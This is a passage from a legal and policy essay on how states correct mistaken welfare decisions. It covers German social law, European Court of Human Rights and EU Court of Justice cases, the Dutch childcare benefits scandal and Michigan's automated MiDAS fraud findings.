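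Parliament has made large exceptions to both protections. In 2011 it cut the arrears under section 44 from four years to one for means-tested support, reasoning that such benefits meet a present need. In unemployment insurance, if the courts settle on a different reading of the law from the agency's, or the Constitutional Court strikes down the statute behind a decision, people with final decisions get the corrected amount only from that point on. A misreading that affected everyone may therefore bring no arrears, even though an individual error can bring four years of them.

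Section 45 protects only people whose award was wrong from the start. If someone's income rises later, section 48 lets the agency reclaim benefits from the date of the rise, even if the person reported it at once. Agencies can also make a provisional award when they do not yet know a claimant's income, and the claimant then has much less reason to rely on it. The German rules are therefore less generous than section 45 alone would suggest for working people with irregular pay, who are the most likely to be overpaid.

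Neither section depends on how the agency made the mistake. Book X has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, and the same withdrawal rules apply to them as to decisions made by a clerk.

### Three cases before the European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights may still require countries without a section 45 to protect people who relied on a wrong decision. Article 1 of its first protocol protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state had a legal basis for taking something, pursued a legitimate aim, and made one person bear an excessive burden. Governments usually pass the first two tests in overpayment cases, so the dispute is about the third.

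In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Moskal v. Poland* (2009), the state had stopped a pension but did not reclaim the money already paid. Maria Moskal, a telecommunications clerk with 31 years of employment, applied in August 2001 for early retirement to care for her seven-year-old son, who had asthma and allergies. She enclosed a specialist's certificate, as the rules required. The social security board awarded her about 1,020 zlotys a month after tax, and she resigned two days later because she could not draw the pension while working. Her pensioner's card was marked "valid indefinitely".

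Ten months later the board looked at the boy's full medical record, decided that he had never been ill enough to qualify, and stopped the pension within a week. The Polish courts agreed after an expert examined him. Moskal then had no benefits until October 2005, when the authorities granted her a different benefit of 523 zlotys a month, about half the pension. They backdated it by three years without interest.

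The judges accepted that authorities must generally be able to correct even their own negligent mistakes, because otherwise people would profit from errors and applicants who were correctly turned down would be treated unfairly. But they held, by four votes to three, that Poland had gone too far. Moskal had given up her job because of the award, lost her only income practically overnight in a region with little work, and waited years for a replacement. The court awarded her €15,000.

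Three judges dissented. They would have objected if Poland had demanded repayment of the ten months' pension, but they thought the majority had in effect required Poland to keep paying a pension, possibly until 2015, to someone who had never qualified. The objection is serious, but the judgment does not order Poland to restore the pension, and the €15,000 award was less than the roughly €18,000 Moskal claimed for lost income alone. The majority's reasons mostly concern how Poland made the correction. A period of notice and a prompt decision on the other benefit would have removed much of the hardship.

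The ruling affected more than one household, since about 120 similar applications were waiting. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Czaja v. Poland* (2012), for example, concerned another parent whose pension the board had revoked. About 76,600 people were receiving this type of pension at the end of 2006. The government said it had picked cases for review at random, while an association of former pensioners said 10 per cent were reviewed. Most awards that might have contained the same mistake were therefore never checked.

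The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018) concerned money already paid, and this time the judges were unanimous. Ilinka Čakarević had lost her job in 1995 when her employer became insolvent, and a psychiatric illness kept her from working. In June 1997 the employment bureau extended her unemployment benefit "until further notice", at 441 kunas a month, about €59. The statute allowed twelve months, but the decision did not mention this limit, and the bureau kept paying until March 2001. It then demanded that she repay 19,451.69 kunas, about €2,600.

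The Croatian courts disagreed about which principle applied. A municipal court dismissed the claim under the unemployment statute, which required people to repay if they had known or should have known that something was wrong. A county court applied the ordinary law of unjust enrichment, found that the payments had no legal basis, and ordered the recipient to repay everything with interest.

In Čakarević v. Croatia, the European Court of Human Rights distinguished between stopping a benefit and reclaiming money the recipient has already spent. A state may revoke a mistaken decision for the future, but a person who did not contribute to the mistake can usually expect to keep past payments unless there are weighty reasons against it. In principle, individuals should not bear the cost of correcting mistakes that are solely the authorities' fault. Croatia had made Čakarević bear the whole cost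 and charged her interest. The employment bureau offered to let her repay in sixty instalments, but the court found this insufficient because she had no income or bank account and had spent the money on living expenses.

The European Court of Human Rights awarded her €2,600 for distress, the same amount as the original demand, and €2,130 in costs. It gave her nothing for the benefits she had lost after March 2001. Croatia had rewritten its unemployment statute in 2017 so that people must repay overpayments under the law of unjust enrichment, the approach that had led to the violation.

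*Casarin v. Italy* (2021) extended this reasoning to pay. According to *Casarin c. Italia*, a summary by the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house of parliament, Amelia Casarin worked for the education ministry for 25 years before transferring in 1998 to INPS, the national social security institute. Her new post paid less, so INPS gave her an allowance to make up the difference. In 2004 doctors diagnosed a completely disabling illness, and she retired early. Four years after the diagnosis, INPS decided it should never have paid the allowance and demanded back everything from 1998 to 2004. A local court ruled for Casarin because she had received the money in good faith, but the appeal court and the Court of Cassation ruled against her.

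Another summary, ECHRCaseLaw's *The decision to reimburse the applicant for compensation as a civil servant*, puts the sum in dispute at €13,288.39. The Strasbourg judges found a violation and awarded Casarin €15,318 for her financial loss and €8,000 for distress. They gave weight to the fact that INPS's job is to administer such payments, that it had taken six years to notice its mistake, and that it bore none of the cost. The Italian courts had ignored her health and her finances.

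*Casarin* also sets out when a recipient can legitimately expect to keep the money. She must have applied in good faith, or the authority must have paid on its own initiative. A public body must have decided to make the payments on an apparent legal basis, and they must have continued long enough to look settled. The authority must not have reserved the right to reclaim them. Payments that plainly lack any basis or result from a simple miscalculation are not protected, because the recipient could have detected the mistake.

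That last condition could be difficult to apply to automated decisions. A program that adds up income wrongly has made a calculation error in the literal sense, but a recipient who never sees the calculation has no way to find it. Since the exception exists because some errors are detectable, it should not cover an error that only the agency could see. None of the three cases involved a computer program, so the court has not had to decide this question.

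### How far the state must absorb the loss

In these cases the state loses when it made the mistake, the recipient acted honestly, and repaying the money or suddenly losing the benefit would cause real hardship. The judgments do not create a general right to keep overpayments, and Italy's highest courts soon had to decide how much of the debt remained.

After *Casarin*, Italian judges asked their Constitutional Court to strike down the Civil Code's general rule on repayment. The disputes concerned an unemployment benefit, a municipal employee's bonus of €49,203.03 and a tax official's leave payments of €17,492.17. The court refused in *Judgment No 8 Year 2023* (2023). It held that the debt survives, but that the duty to act in good faith limits how a public body collects it. The body must offer instalments suited to the person's means. If the person's circumstances require it, a judge can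 postpone recovery or limit it to part of the debt.

The reading is defensible, because the Strasbourg court always looked at the person's circumstances and never declared such debts void. But it means people like Čakarević can face years of negotiation over money they cannot repay, and it puts the burden of going to court on them. A separate statute protects most Italian pensioners better, by barring the state from recovering an overpaid pension unless the recipient knew about the mistake. The Italian Constitutional Court treated that difference between pensions and other benefits as a choice for parliament.

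*Overpayments*, from the British anti-poverty charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), goes further. It suggests that *Čakarević* could protect people from having to repay overpayments even if they never asked the department whether their payments were right. People who did ask and received a false assurance have a stronger case under ordinary British public law. Richmond, who lost his pension after receiving such an assurance, might have fared better in Britain.

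The European Court of Human Rights has added little since. *Article 1 of Protocol No. 1*, its running list of selected property cases, describes none between December 2023 and November 2026 as a dispute over benefits that officials overpaid by mistake. The closest is a 2025 judgment on Lithuanian companies that had to return part of the price the state had overpaid for COVID-19 tests.

### When EU law requires a second look

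All three human rights cases involved people who had received too much. If an agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit and that person lets the decision become final, they need a way to reopen it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which is separate from the court in Strasbourg, created a narrow way to do this in *Kühne & Heitz* (2004).

Kühne & Heitz, a Dutch company, exported poultry in the 1980s with subsidies from a Dutch agency. The agency later decided that the company had declared the meat under the wrong customs heading, and it reclaimed nearly a million guilders. In 1991 the company lost its appeal in a Dutch court whose decisions were final. That court did not ask the Court of Justice what the customs rules meant. Three years later, in another company's case, the Court of Justice interpreted the rules in a way that supported Kühne & Heitz. The company then asked for its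 money back.

The Court of Justice held that EU law does not generally require agencies to reopen final decisions. It recognised a duty to re-examine one, however, when four conditions are met:

- National law gives the agency the power to reopen the decision.
- The decision became final because a court of last instance upheld it.
- A later ruling by the Court of Justice shows that the national court misread EU law, and that court had not referred the question.
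- The person complained to the agency immediately after learning of the later ruling.

Even then, the agency only has to re-examine the decision, which may not lead to repayment, and it must consider the interests of third parties. The second condition excludes nearly everyone caught by a mass error, since most of them never appealed, let alone to the highest court. The ruling also applies only to questions of EU law. These can include the benefits of people who have worked in several member states, but most mistakes in national benefits don't involve EU law.

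Two German telecommunications companies tested the second condition in *i-21 Germany and Arcor* (2006). They had paid licence fees that regulators based on a forecast of thirty years' administrative costs, and had not appealed within the one-month deadline. A competitor that did appeal won. The Court of Justice ruled that *Kühne & Heitz* did not apply to companies that had not used their right to appeal. But it also held that if German law required an agency to withdraw a decision that was manifestly unlawful under domestic law, the agency had to do the same for one that manifestly conflicted with EU law. A country with a rule like section 44 must therefore extend it to EU claims, but a country without such a rule need not create one.

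The Court of Justice relaxed the test slightly in *Kempter* (2008), a case about a German cattle exporter. It held that a person need not have raised the EU law point in the original case, and that EU law sets no deadline for requesting a re-examination, although member states may impose a reasonable one.

The Court of Justice went further in *Byankov* (2012). Bulgaria had banned Hristo Byankov from leaving the country because of an unpaid private debt, and he had not appealed. About three years later he asked the authorities to lift the ban, but they replied that the decision was final and that none of the grounds for reopening applied. The ban had no end date, and nobody was obliged to review it. The Court ruled that legal certainty could not justify keeping an unlawful restriction in force indefinitely merely because the person had missed the deadline for challenging it.

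## Dutch childcare benefits, 2005 to 2019: full repayment and closed cases

Every monthly payment of Dutch childcare benefit was provisional, and the German rules give little protection to people with provisional awards. A parent estimated her income and childcare costs for the year, and the benefits service of the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst/Toeslagen) paid her an advance each month. After the year ended, the service calculated the final benefit from her actual income and costs. If the advances exceeded the final benefit, she owed the difference.

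In 2019 the average recipient's childcare cost €6,500, of which the state paid €4,700 and the parent €1,800. These figures come from *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), in which judges of the Council of State (Raad van State), the final court of appeal for these cases, reviewed their own rulings.

The scheme began in January 2005. For five years the service mostly paid the advances without checking them systematically, which it started doing only after 2009. It was still demanding repayment for 2005 to 2009 as late as 2014, so parents could face demands for several years at once, totalling tens of thousands of euros. Before 2012 the money generally went to parents, who had to pass it on to a childminder, and many parents had kept no records.

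### A small shortfall and a whole year's benefit

Parents had to prove what they had paid for childcare, but the Childcare Act contained no rule for those who could prove only part of it. Under the benefits service's all-or-nothing rule, a parent who could not show that she had paid the full bill for the year had no right to any benefit for that year and had to repay every advance.

A finance ministry decree that later replaced this all-or-nothing rule contains a worked example (Staatscourant, 2019). A nursery charges €10,000 for the year. The parent receives €9,000 in advances and should add €1,000 herself, but she adds only €500. Under the decree, her benefit is 90 per cent of the €9,500 that the nursery received, or €8,550, so she repays €450. Under the old rule she would have repaid the full €9,000.

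In a case from January 2018, a parent lost the whole year's benefit because €190 of a €17,062 bill was unpaid, as officials told the state secretary in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Notitie n.a.v. uitspraak Raad van State over kinderopvangtoeslag* (2019). The judges did overlook what they called rounding differences, such as €48 on a bill of €5,800. A gap of 0.8 per cent was therefore harmless, while a gap of 1.1 per cent could cost a parent everything. (The officials added that the judges seemed to be stricter when the advances had exceeded the costs, and the judges' own review describes the €190 case as needing some qualification.)

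The judges decided another mother's case in February 2020, and Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) published the decision with a commentary. The service first set her advance for 2014 at €25,024, cut it to nothing in February, restored it in April and lowered it to €15,991 in June. She said she had reported four times that her eldest daughter no longer needed childcare. Her childcare bill for 2014 was €17,500, of which the centre received €14,291 (82 per cent). In October 2015 the service set her benefit for 2014 at nil.

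She argued that she could not pay the rest because she had never received the full advance. The service replied that it had kept back €8,265 to settle earlier debts. Its computer system could not reprint the letters telling her this, but the judges accepted printouts of the transactions instead. If the missing money was why she could not pay, the service's recovery of old debts had helped to create a new one.

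Missing paperwork could have the same effect. Parents needed a valid written agreement with their childminder. Drahmann and Jongkind note that the ministry later gave a missing signature as an example of a small defect with large consequences for a family that met every substantive condition.

### How the service chose whom to check

The self-learning model picked out risky applications but did not calculate debts. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Once an official asked a parent for proof, any gap in her records could leave her with a debt for the whole year under the all-or-nothing rule. Parents whom the model picked therefore faced a risk that others with equally poor records did not.

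The service also investigated parents in groups. An anti-fraud team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), identified childminding agencies it suspected of organising fraud, then investigated the parents who used them. Its eleventh investigation, CAF 11, concerned the clients of an agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the service had abruptly stopped the benefits of 232 families and treated them with disproportionate harshness.

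In this way, one suspicion about an agency led to the same mistake in hundreds of files. Staff who later handled compensation claims used *Hersteloperatie kinderopvangtoeslag (KOT) Informatievergaringskader (PZB)* (2020), a checklist for recognising biased investigations. Its headings include an early stop to payments, a broad demand for documents, no follow-up request for missing documents, and rejection over the slightest irregularity.

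In March 2017 the judges ruled in a CAF 11 case that the service had stopped payments carelessly and in breach of the rules on suspending them. Two days later Sandra Palmen, a legal coordinator at the service, drafted a memo that sharply criticised its treatment of the parents. The tax authority did nothing with the memo in the end, according to an accountants' reconstruction that the Raad van State cites.

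### Why a final decision stayed closed

A parent who disagreed with a demand had six weeks to object to the benefits service. If it rejected her objection, she could go to a district court and then to the Council of State. If she missed a deadline or lost her last appeal, the decision became final, and three sets of rules then kept it closed.

Under a doctrine called *formele rechtskracht* ("formal legal force"), Dutch civil courts must treat a final decision as lawful, both in its content and in the way the agency made it. A parent therefore could not sue for damages on the ground that the demand had been wrong. The courts seldom allow exceptions. For years, for example, the Council of State upheld orders requiring drivers to install an expensive alcohol lock in their cars, but in 2015 it began to annul such orders as disproportionate. Drivers whose orders were already final got nothing,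 and in 2017 the Supreme Court declined to make an exception for them.

Under Article 4:6 of the General Administrative Law Act, anyone who asks an agency for the same thing twice must put forward new facts or changed circumstances. If they have none, the agency may refuse by referring to its earlier decision. A later court ruling does not normally count as a new fact. The American rule that a new interpretation of the law is not good cause for reopening has much the same effect. However, the article allows the agency to refuse but does not require it to, so the agency can still look at the case again.

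The benefits statute had its own provision for revising a benefit year in the parent's favour, which applied for five years after the last day of that year and ordinarily did not cover errors that came to light only through later case law or policy. In May 2019 officials at the Ministry of Finance advised the state secretary that parents with final decisions could not in principle benefit from a more lenient ruling that judges had just given. They said the state secretary had the power to make an exception, but that this was unusual and might set a precedent for "other sensitive files".

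Until June 2016, the statute set no comparable limit on how far back the service could go to recover advances.

Most of these parents had little chance of winning an appeal. A parent who had paid 95 per cent of her bill and appealed in 2014 would almost certainly have lost, because the highest court had already approved the rule. A lawyer would have been right to advise her not to spend money on an appeal, but five years later that advice would have left her with a decision that was already final.

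### The judges' rulings from 2011 to April 2019

The Council of State received 24 childcare benefit cases from 2008 to 2010, 128 in 2011 and 209 in 2012. In the first cases about benefits set at nil, parents could prove few or no payments. One family could account for €1,600 out of €60,000. Some childminding agencies were dishonest, and lower courts also suspected some parents of deliberate abuse. In these cases the judges approved the service's all-or-nothing reading of the law.

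From December 2012 they applied the same reading to parents who had paid most of the bill but not their own contribution. They regarded the contribution as a core condition because parliament had not intended childcare to be free. The service argued that it caught few of the parents who did not pay their contribution, so recovering only the unpaid amount would leave parents no reason to pay it. The difficulty was real, but a modest penalty on top of the missing amount would also have given them a reason to pay.

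The district court in Rotterdam disagreed with the Council of State and reduced benefits in proportion to the shortfall. It also wrote to the Council of State, and judges from both levels discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014, but the court never received a reply. The Council's judges debated the full-repayment rule intensively in 2014 and again in 2016, and kept it both times.

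The judges of the Raad van State softened the full-repayment rule in limited ways rather than abandoning it. On 1 June 2016 they limited recovery to five years. A week later they confirmed that rounding differences did not matter, and ruled that the tax service could not recover money if it had asked a parent for documents, received them and then left them untouched for at least three years. From 2015 they also encouraged settlements, which ended about a hundred cases. The settlements helped those families, but nobody kept a register of them or told the lower courts, so other parents could not use them. The Raad van State concluded that settling the hardest cases had probably kept its judges from abandoning the rule.

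A parent from the CAF 11 investigation brought the case that led to the last of these adjustments. At a hearing in October 2018, the judges suggested that her bank statements showed she had paid enough for 2013. The service checked again, found she was €115 short and still refused her any benefit for that year, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's draft answers to parliament. In April 2019 the judges ruled that the service could not hold such a small gap against someone who had paid her invoices every month.

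### What changed on 23 October 2019

Six months later the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two rulings on the same day. One ruling, on the right to benefit, involved parents who had received €15,937 for each of two years and could not account for €2,174.30 in one year and €8,016 in the other. The judges held that the Childcare Act allowed the service to award a benefit for the part of the costs that a parent had paid, and that the result had to be proportionate.

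The other ruling, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) published with a separate commentary, concerned recovery from a parent who could not show that she had paid anything. She was a mother of five on a minimum income and owed €34,566 for 2010. Two people at a childminding agency had applied in her name and received the money in the agency's account, and hardly any childcare took place. A criminal court had convicted them, but the service maintained that she, as the applicant, was responsible for the whole amount.

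Under Article 26 of the general statute on income-related benefits, the recipient owes the amount to be recovered "in its entirety". The judges had always read this as requiring the service to collect everything. They now held that it described the recipient's debt but did not require the service to claim all of it. The service therefore had to weigh the consequences for the family, and in special circumstances it could reduce or drop the claim. The judges found full recovery from a victim of the fraud disproportionate and gave the service 26 weeks to decide again.

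The mother benefited from the ruling partly because the service was slow. It demanded the money in August 2011 but did not reject her objection until March 2017, so her case was still open when the law changed. A parent with the same debt who got a prompt answer and then lost or gave up would already have had a final decision.

Some large debts remained under the new reading. In December 2019 the judges turned down a parent because they did not consider the parent's circumstances special enough. In September 2020 they held that another condition in the Childcare Act still allowed no exceptions (ruling also annotated in Drahmann and Jongkind, 2021). The mother who had paid 82 per cent of her bill got €11,007 for 2014, but by the service's figures she had received €20,138 in payments and offsets, which would still leave an overpayment of about €9,100.

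The judges did not reopen any final decisions and left the benefits service to decide what to do about cases it had already closed. The Raad van State later described this as deliberately creating an opening for the parents in those cases, but the opening gave them no right to anything. The ministry's first decree was retroactive only to the date of the rulings and contained no policy on requests to reopen earlier years.

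In April 2020 the ministry issued a new decree that allowed the service to revise some final decisions in the parent's favour, including decisions that had reduced a benefit to nil because of partial payment (Staatscourant, 2020). Drahmann and Jongkind pointed out that the reduction had to be at least €1,500 and that no more than five years could have passed since the end of the benefit year. For 2014 that period had ended on 31 December 2019, almost four months before the decree. Yet an official advisory committee had found that the biased investigations took place mainly in 2014 and 2015. The mother in the February 2020 case avoided the limit only because she had asked for a revision in 2015. The government concluded that it needed new legislation to reach the older years, and this became part of the later recovery operation.

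### Did the statute leave any choice?

For years the service argued that the law gave it no discretion. In their 2019 memo, the ministry's officials wrote that the service had seen too little room for leniency in the €115 case because the case law was so strict. They thought a really different approach would require new legislation.

The history of the benefits statute gave some support for this. Before parliament passed it, the Council of State's advisory division, which comments on bills, warned that a mass scheme like this needed a hardship clause. The government left the clause out, and parliament voted down amendments to add one. In 2014 parliament also rejected a motion to investigate how harshly the service was recovering money. The judges took the missing clause as evidence that the legislature had wanted strict rules.

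The argument is much stronger for recovery than for the right to benefit. Article 26 says that the recipient owes the whole amount, and Drahmann and Jongkind thought the old interpretation was the most natural reading of the text, even though they welcomed the new one. But the Childcare Act had no provision on partial payment. The service itself filled that gap with the all-or-nothing rule, persuaded the judges to accept it, and then cited their rulings as the reason it had no choice.

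The service also had more freedom in practice than it admitted. It settled about a hundred cases when the judges pressed it to. Its staff had concluded as early as 2013 that taking back a whole year's benefit over a very small shortfall was disproportionate, but a plan to change the practice was not carried out. An individual official could reasonably say that the highest court had decided the matter, but the service's leadership could have asked the ministry for a different policy. The judges could also have changed their interpretation at any time, as they eventually did without any change in the law.

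### The parliamentary inquiry and the judges' review

In March 2020 the Ministry of Finance apologised to the parents. It blamed sometimes biased fraud control, disproportionate "all or nothing" rules, a lack of humanity at the service, and strong political and social pressure to fight fraud. Parliament ordered an inquiry that July, and its committee questioned witnesses under oath.

In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), published on 17 December 2020, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law and that many parents had never stood a chance. The committee blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the benefits service. It concluded that administrative judges had for years upheld a very harsh application of the rules that the law did not require, and had neglected their duty to protect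 individuals. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

The president of the Council of State's judicial division, Van Ettekoven (2021), replied in a law journal that same month. He thought it decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to pass legal judgment on the highest administrative court. But he then led a review of the division's rulings from February to November 2021. Two working groups analysed the case law and interviewed parents, lawyers, representatives of the service and the judges, while a committee of outsiders supervised the work.

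The Raad van State accepted the main criticism, that its judges could and should have abandoned the all-or-nothing rule earlier, and apologised for failing to give parents the protection they were entitled to expect. The review found several reasons for the delay. Judges had attached great importance to treating like cases alike, and some found it difficult to raise their unease about the outcome of a particular case. They had also believed the service's assurance that parents who were not seriously at fault could pay what they could afford for 24 months and would then owe nothing more. But the service sometimes overestimated what parents could afford because it left out certain debts. Parents had to challenge its collection methods in the civil courts, so the administrative judges saw little of how the service treated parents.

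The review still defends the rule for parents who could not account for any of the money. That defence may be right about their entitlement to benefit, but it is too generous about how the judges handled recovery. The mother who owed €34,566 could not account for any of the money either, because other people had taken it. Before October 2019, the judges' interpretation would have made her repay all of it.

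The judges did not reopen any completed appeals as part of their review. Parents who wanted the Council of State to revise an old ruling had to request this themselves.

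## Michigan's automated fraud findings, from 2013

In the Dutch scheme, a model picked out risky parents and officials then decided what they owed. Michigan's MiDAS system could pick out claimants, decide what they owed and collect the money. It opened for claimants in October 2013. By the time the Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, the system had issued fraud findings in more than 60,000 cases, most of them without an agency employee's involvement.

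### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The process began by comparing the wages employers reported with what claimants had said about their work. MiDAS searched the records of current claimants and of anyone who had drawn benefits in the six years before its launch, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

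People claim unemployment benefit by the week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter, so the agency averaged each quarter's wages across its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other nine. Averaging gives her $400 in every week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in the nine weeks for which she truthfully reported none. Robodebt later used the same faulty method with annual income.

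MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. One question was whether the claimant had "intentionally" given false information to obtain benefits, according to vLex's text of *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an early ruling in the federal litigation. The agency's previous form had included the facts behind the allegation and a warning that not responding would lead to a finding of fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the new form had neither. A claimant could easily think a reply was optional, but not responding still counted as fraud.

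The agency then sent the claimant three documents. In the first, it explained why it thought it had overpaid her. In the second, which had the same title and form number, it accused her of misleading it but did not explain why it believed she had done so on purpose. In the third, a list of overpayments, it demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of twice the amount, or four times if the amount was $500 or more. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the federal case is named.

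If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent her a demand to repay the benefits, plus the penalty and interest. If she did not pay, it sent requests for her tax refunds to the federal and state tax authorities. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

### Notices that people did not see

Many claimants had agreed to receive messages through an online account, with an email alert when something arrived. This worked reasonably well while they were claiming, because they had to log in. But MiDAS fraud accusations often came months or years after a person's last payment, when they had no reason to look. Cahoo stopped drawing benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her account in May 2014, and the fraud finding appeared a year later. She admitted she had deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer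 claiming.

Paper notices were not much more reliable. Kristen Mendyk, whose benefits had ended before MiDAS existed, had moved, and the agency sent its questionnaire and three fraud findings to her old address. It then took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016. She said she learned of the findings only in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with two years of seizures and with her listing the debt when she filed for bankruptcy in December 2016. But the letters certainly went astray, and when the agency reviewed her case in October 2016, the post office returned the notice of the result as undeliverable too.

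Both women were partly responsible for keeping in touch with the agency, and Mendyk accepted that she had mistakenly misreported her wages. The notices made things worse by giving the 30-day appeal deadline without mentioning that a person with good cause could appeal late.

### What the 93 per cent figure counts

In the spring of 2016 the Michigan congressman Sander Levin asked the state to review every fraud finding made since the system was automated. The governor's office replied that state law did not allow it to review cases more than a year old. Levin said the US Department of Labor had told the state that this limit did not apply to cases it had handled in breach of federal rules, as Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016) reported. He added that the federal government paid to administer the programme and could withhold the money. After the federal government became involved, the agency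 reviewed findings up to almost four years old.

The first results, in December 2016, covered 22,427 findings made entirely by computer. The agency overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462, according to the Associated Press (2017), which is the source of the 93 per cent figure. The agency carried out the review with the US Department of Labor overseeing it, although judges have since credited the review to Michigan's Auditor General.

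According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the finished review was larger and covered every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed.

| Group of cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first results (December 2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
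| Computer only, completed review (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases in the completed review | 62,784 | about 70% |

The 93 per cent figure applies to about a third of the cases and overstates the error rate for the rest. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about three quarters of the computer's remaining findings. The 44 per cent figure is in some ways more worrying, because an investigator was involved in those cases.

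By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in the group with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Of those reversals, 72 per cent concerned quarterly wages that the agency had averaged, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency upheld such a finding only if the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some findings were therefore reversed because nobody could prove them after several years, which is a good reason to drop an accusation of fraud but does not show that the accusation was false.

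In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. The reversal removed the penalty, which was by far the larger part of the bill, but did not settle whether they still owed the original overpayment.

The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, estimated in WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* that the state had taken $80 million to $100 million. Some of the difference between the two figures may be benefits that people did owe, but no public accounting confirms this. Gorchow (2019) reported in *Those Wronged By Unemployment System Get Their Chance* that the state said it had repaid all the money it wrongly collected. Gorchow also reported that 1,100 of the roughly 37,000 people wrongly accused had filed for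 bankruptcy, though some might have done so anyway.

Penalties and interest from the fraud accusations went into a state fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Calabresi's argument for making agencies bear the cost of their mistakes assumes that the mistakes cost them something, but Michigan's mistakes brought in money until someone challenged them.

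### Two sections and their time limits

Two sections of the Michigan Employment Security Act govern old decisions. Section 32a sets the appeal deadline and the reopening limit, and Section 62 sets the recovery limit.

| Action | Section | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant asks for a review, or the agency starts one itself | 32a | 30 days from the notice |
| Either side has the decision reopened for good cause | 32a | One year from the notice; three years if it found fraud (since July 2018) |
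| The agency issues a first decision demanding repayment | 62, as it stood in 2017 | Generally three years; earlier versions allowed six for fraud |

During the MiDAS years, the time limit for reopening a decision was one year in every case, including fraud. A 2017 act extended the limit to three years for fraud findings, effective 1 July 2018. By then even the latest automatic findings were almost three years old, so the extension came too late for nearly everyone who had received one.

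The time limits also favoured the agency. It had three years to accuse someone, or six in a fraud case under the older text, while the person accused had 30 days to respond, or at most a year with a good excuse. Section 62 removed its time limit for anyone who had made an intentional false statement. A mistaken finding of fraud could therefore expose a person to penalties and remove the time limit that would have protected them.

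Section 32a protects claimants who relied on an award in one respect. If the agency reopens, for good cause, a decision that nobody challenged in time, the new decision generally does not apply to weeks for which the agency has already paid benefits. The exceptions are clerical errors, false statements and failures to disclose important facts. If an honest claimant's award was a mistake of judgement, the correction therefore applies only to weeks not yet paid, but a claimant whom the agency accuses of fraud does not get this protection.

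The legislature revised section 32a again in 2024, with effect from 17 July 2026. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* now requires the agency to reopen a case for good cause, which was previously at the agency's discretion. Good cause includes proof that a notice went to the wrong address. The agency must also check for a newer address with the state's motor vehicle and tax departments and the postal service before it sends a fraud finding.

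That would probably have found Mendyk. But the three years still run from the day the agency posts the notice, even if the recipient never gets it. By her own account, Mendyk discovered the findings more than three years after the first one, so the new duty to reopen would not have helped her with it.

### The missing first step

The agency lost many of its old findings because it had issued them as "redeterminations" without first issuing a "determination". Under Michigan law, the determination comes first. A person who disagrees with it can protest, and the agency must then review the case. It usually issues a redetermination, which the person can appeal to an administrative law judge.

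Frank Lucente applied for extended benefits in February 2010 and started a full-time job two weeks later, but until June he kept certifying that he was unemployed. The agency demanded $4,794 in benefits and $18,276 in penalties. Michael Herzog did much the same for about five weeks in 2016, and the agency demanded $1,810 in benefits and $7,240 in penalties. Lucente's notices came three years before MiDAS, and Herzog's came two years after the automatic findings had ended. Both men had clearly received money they were not owed, and the agency had acted within a year.

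In *Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs/Unemployment Insurance Agency v Lucente* (2021), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court set the demands aside. Chief Justice Bridget McCormack held that section 62 allows the agency to accuse someone of fraud long after the short periods in section 32a have ended, because fraud is a new issue that was not raised when the benefits were paid. But the agency must begin with a determination. If it begins with a redetermination, the person loses the right to protest and have the agency review its own decision, and a court can set the finding aside for that reason.

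The agency called this a harmless labelling mistake, since both men could still put their case to an independent judge. McCormack answered that this reasoning would let the agency skip the first step every time. If someone appealed, the agency would say the hearing had fixed the mistake, and if they did not, it would say the decision was final. She conceded that the agency's argument might have succeeded if the question had been whether the men had received a constitutionally fair procedure, but the question was whether the agency had followed the statute.

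Justice Brian Zahra, joined by Justice David Viviano, agreed that the agency had to issue a determination but thought it had done so. In his view, the notices were determinations with the wrong title. The notices cited section 62 and included the reasons the men were disqualified, the amounts they owed, and their right to appeal. The agency had sent them in time, and both men had appealed. He argued that the majority had put form over substance, and that the court should judge the notices by their content rather than their label, as courts do in other areas of law.

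Justice Elizabeth Welch took a position between the two. She agreed that the accusations of fraud and the demands for repayment were invalid, but she read the statute to mean that each benefit cheque was a decision that the person was eligible. On that reading, the agency could reopen the decision if it had good cause, so she would have sent the cases back to determine whether it did.

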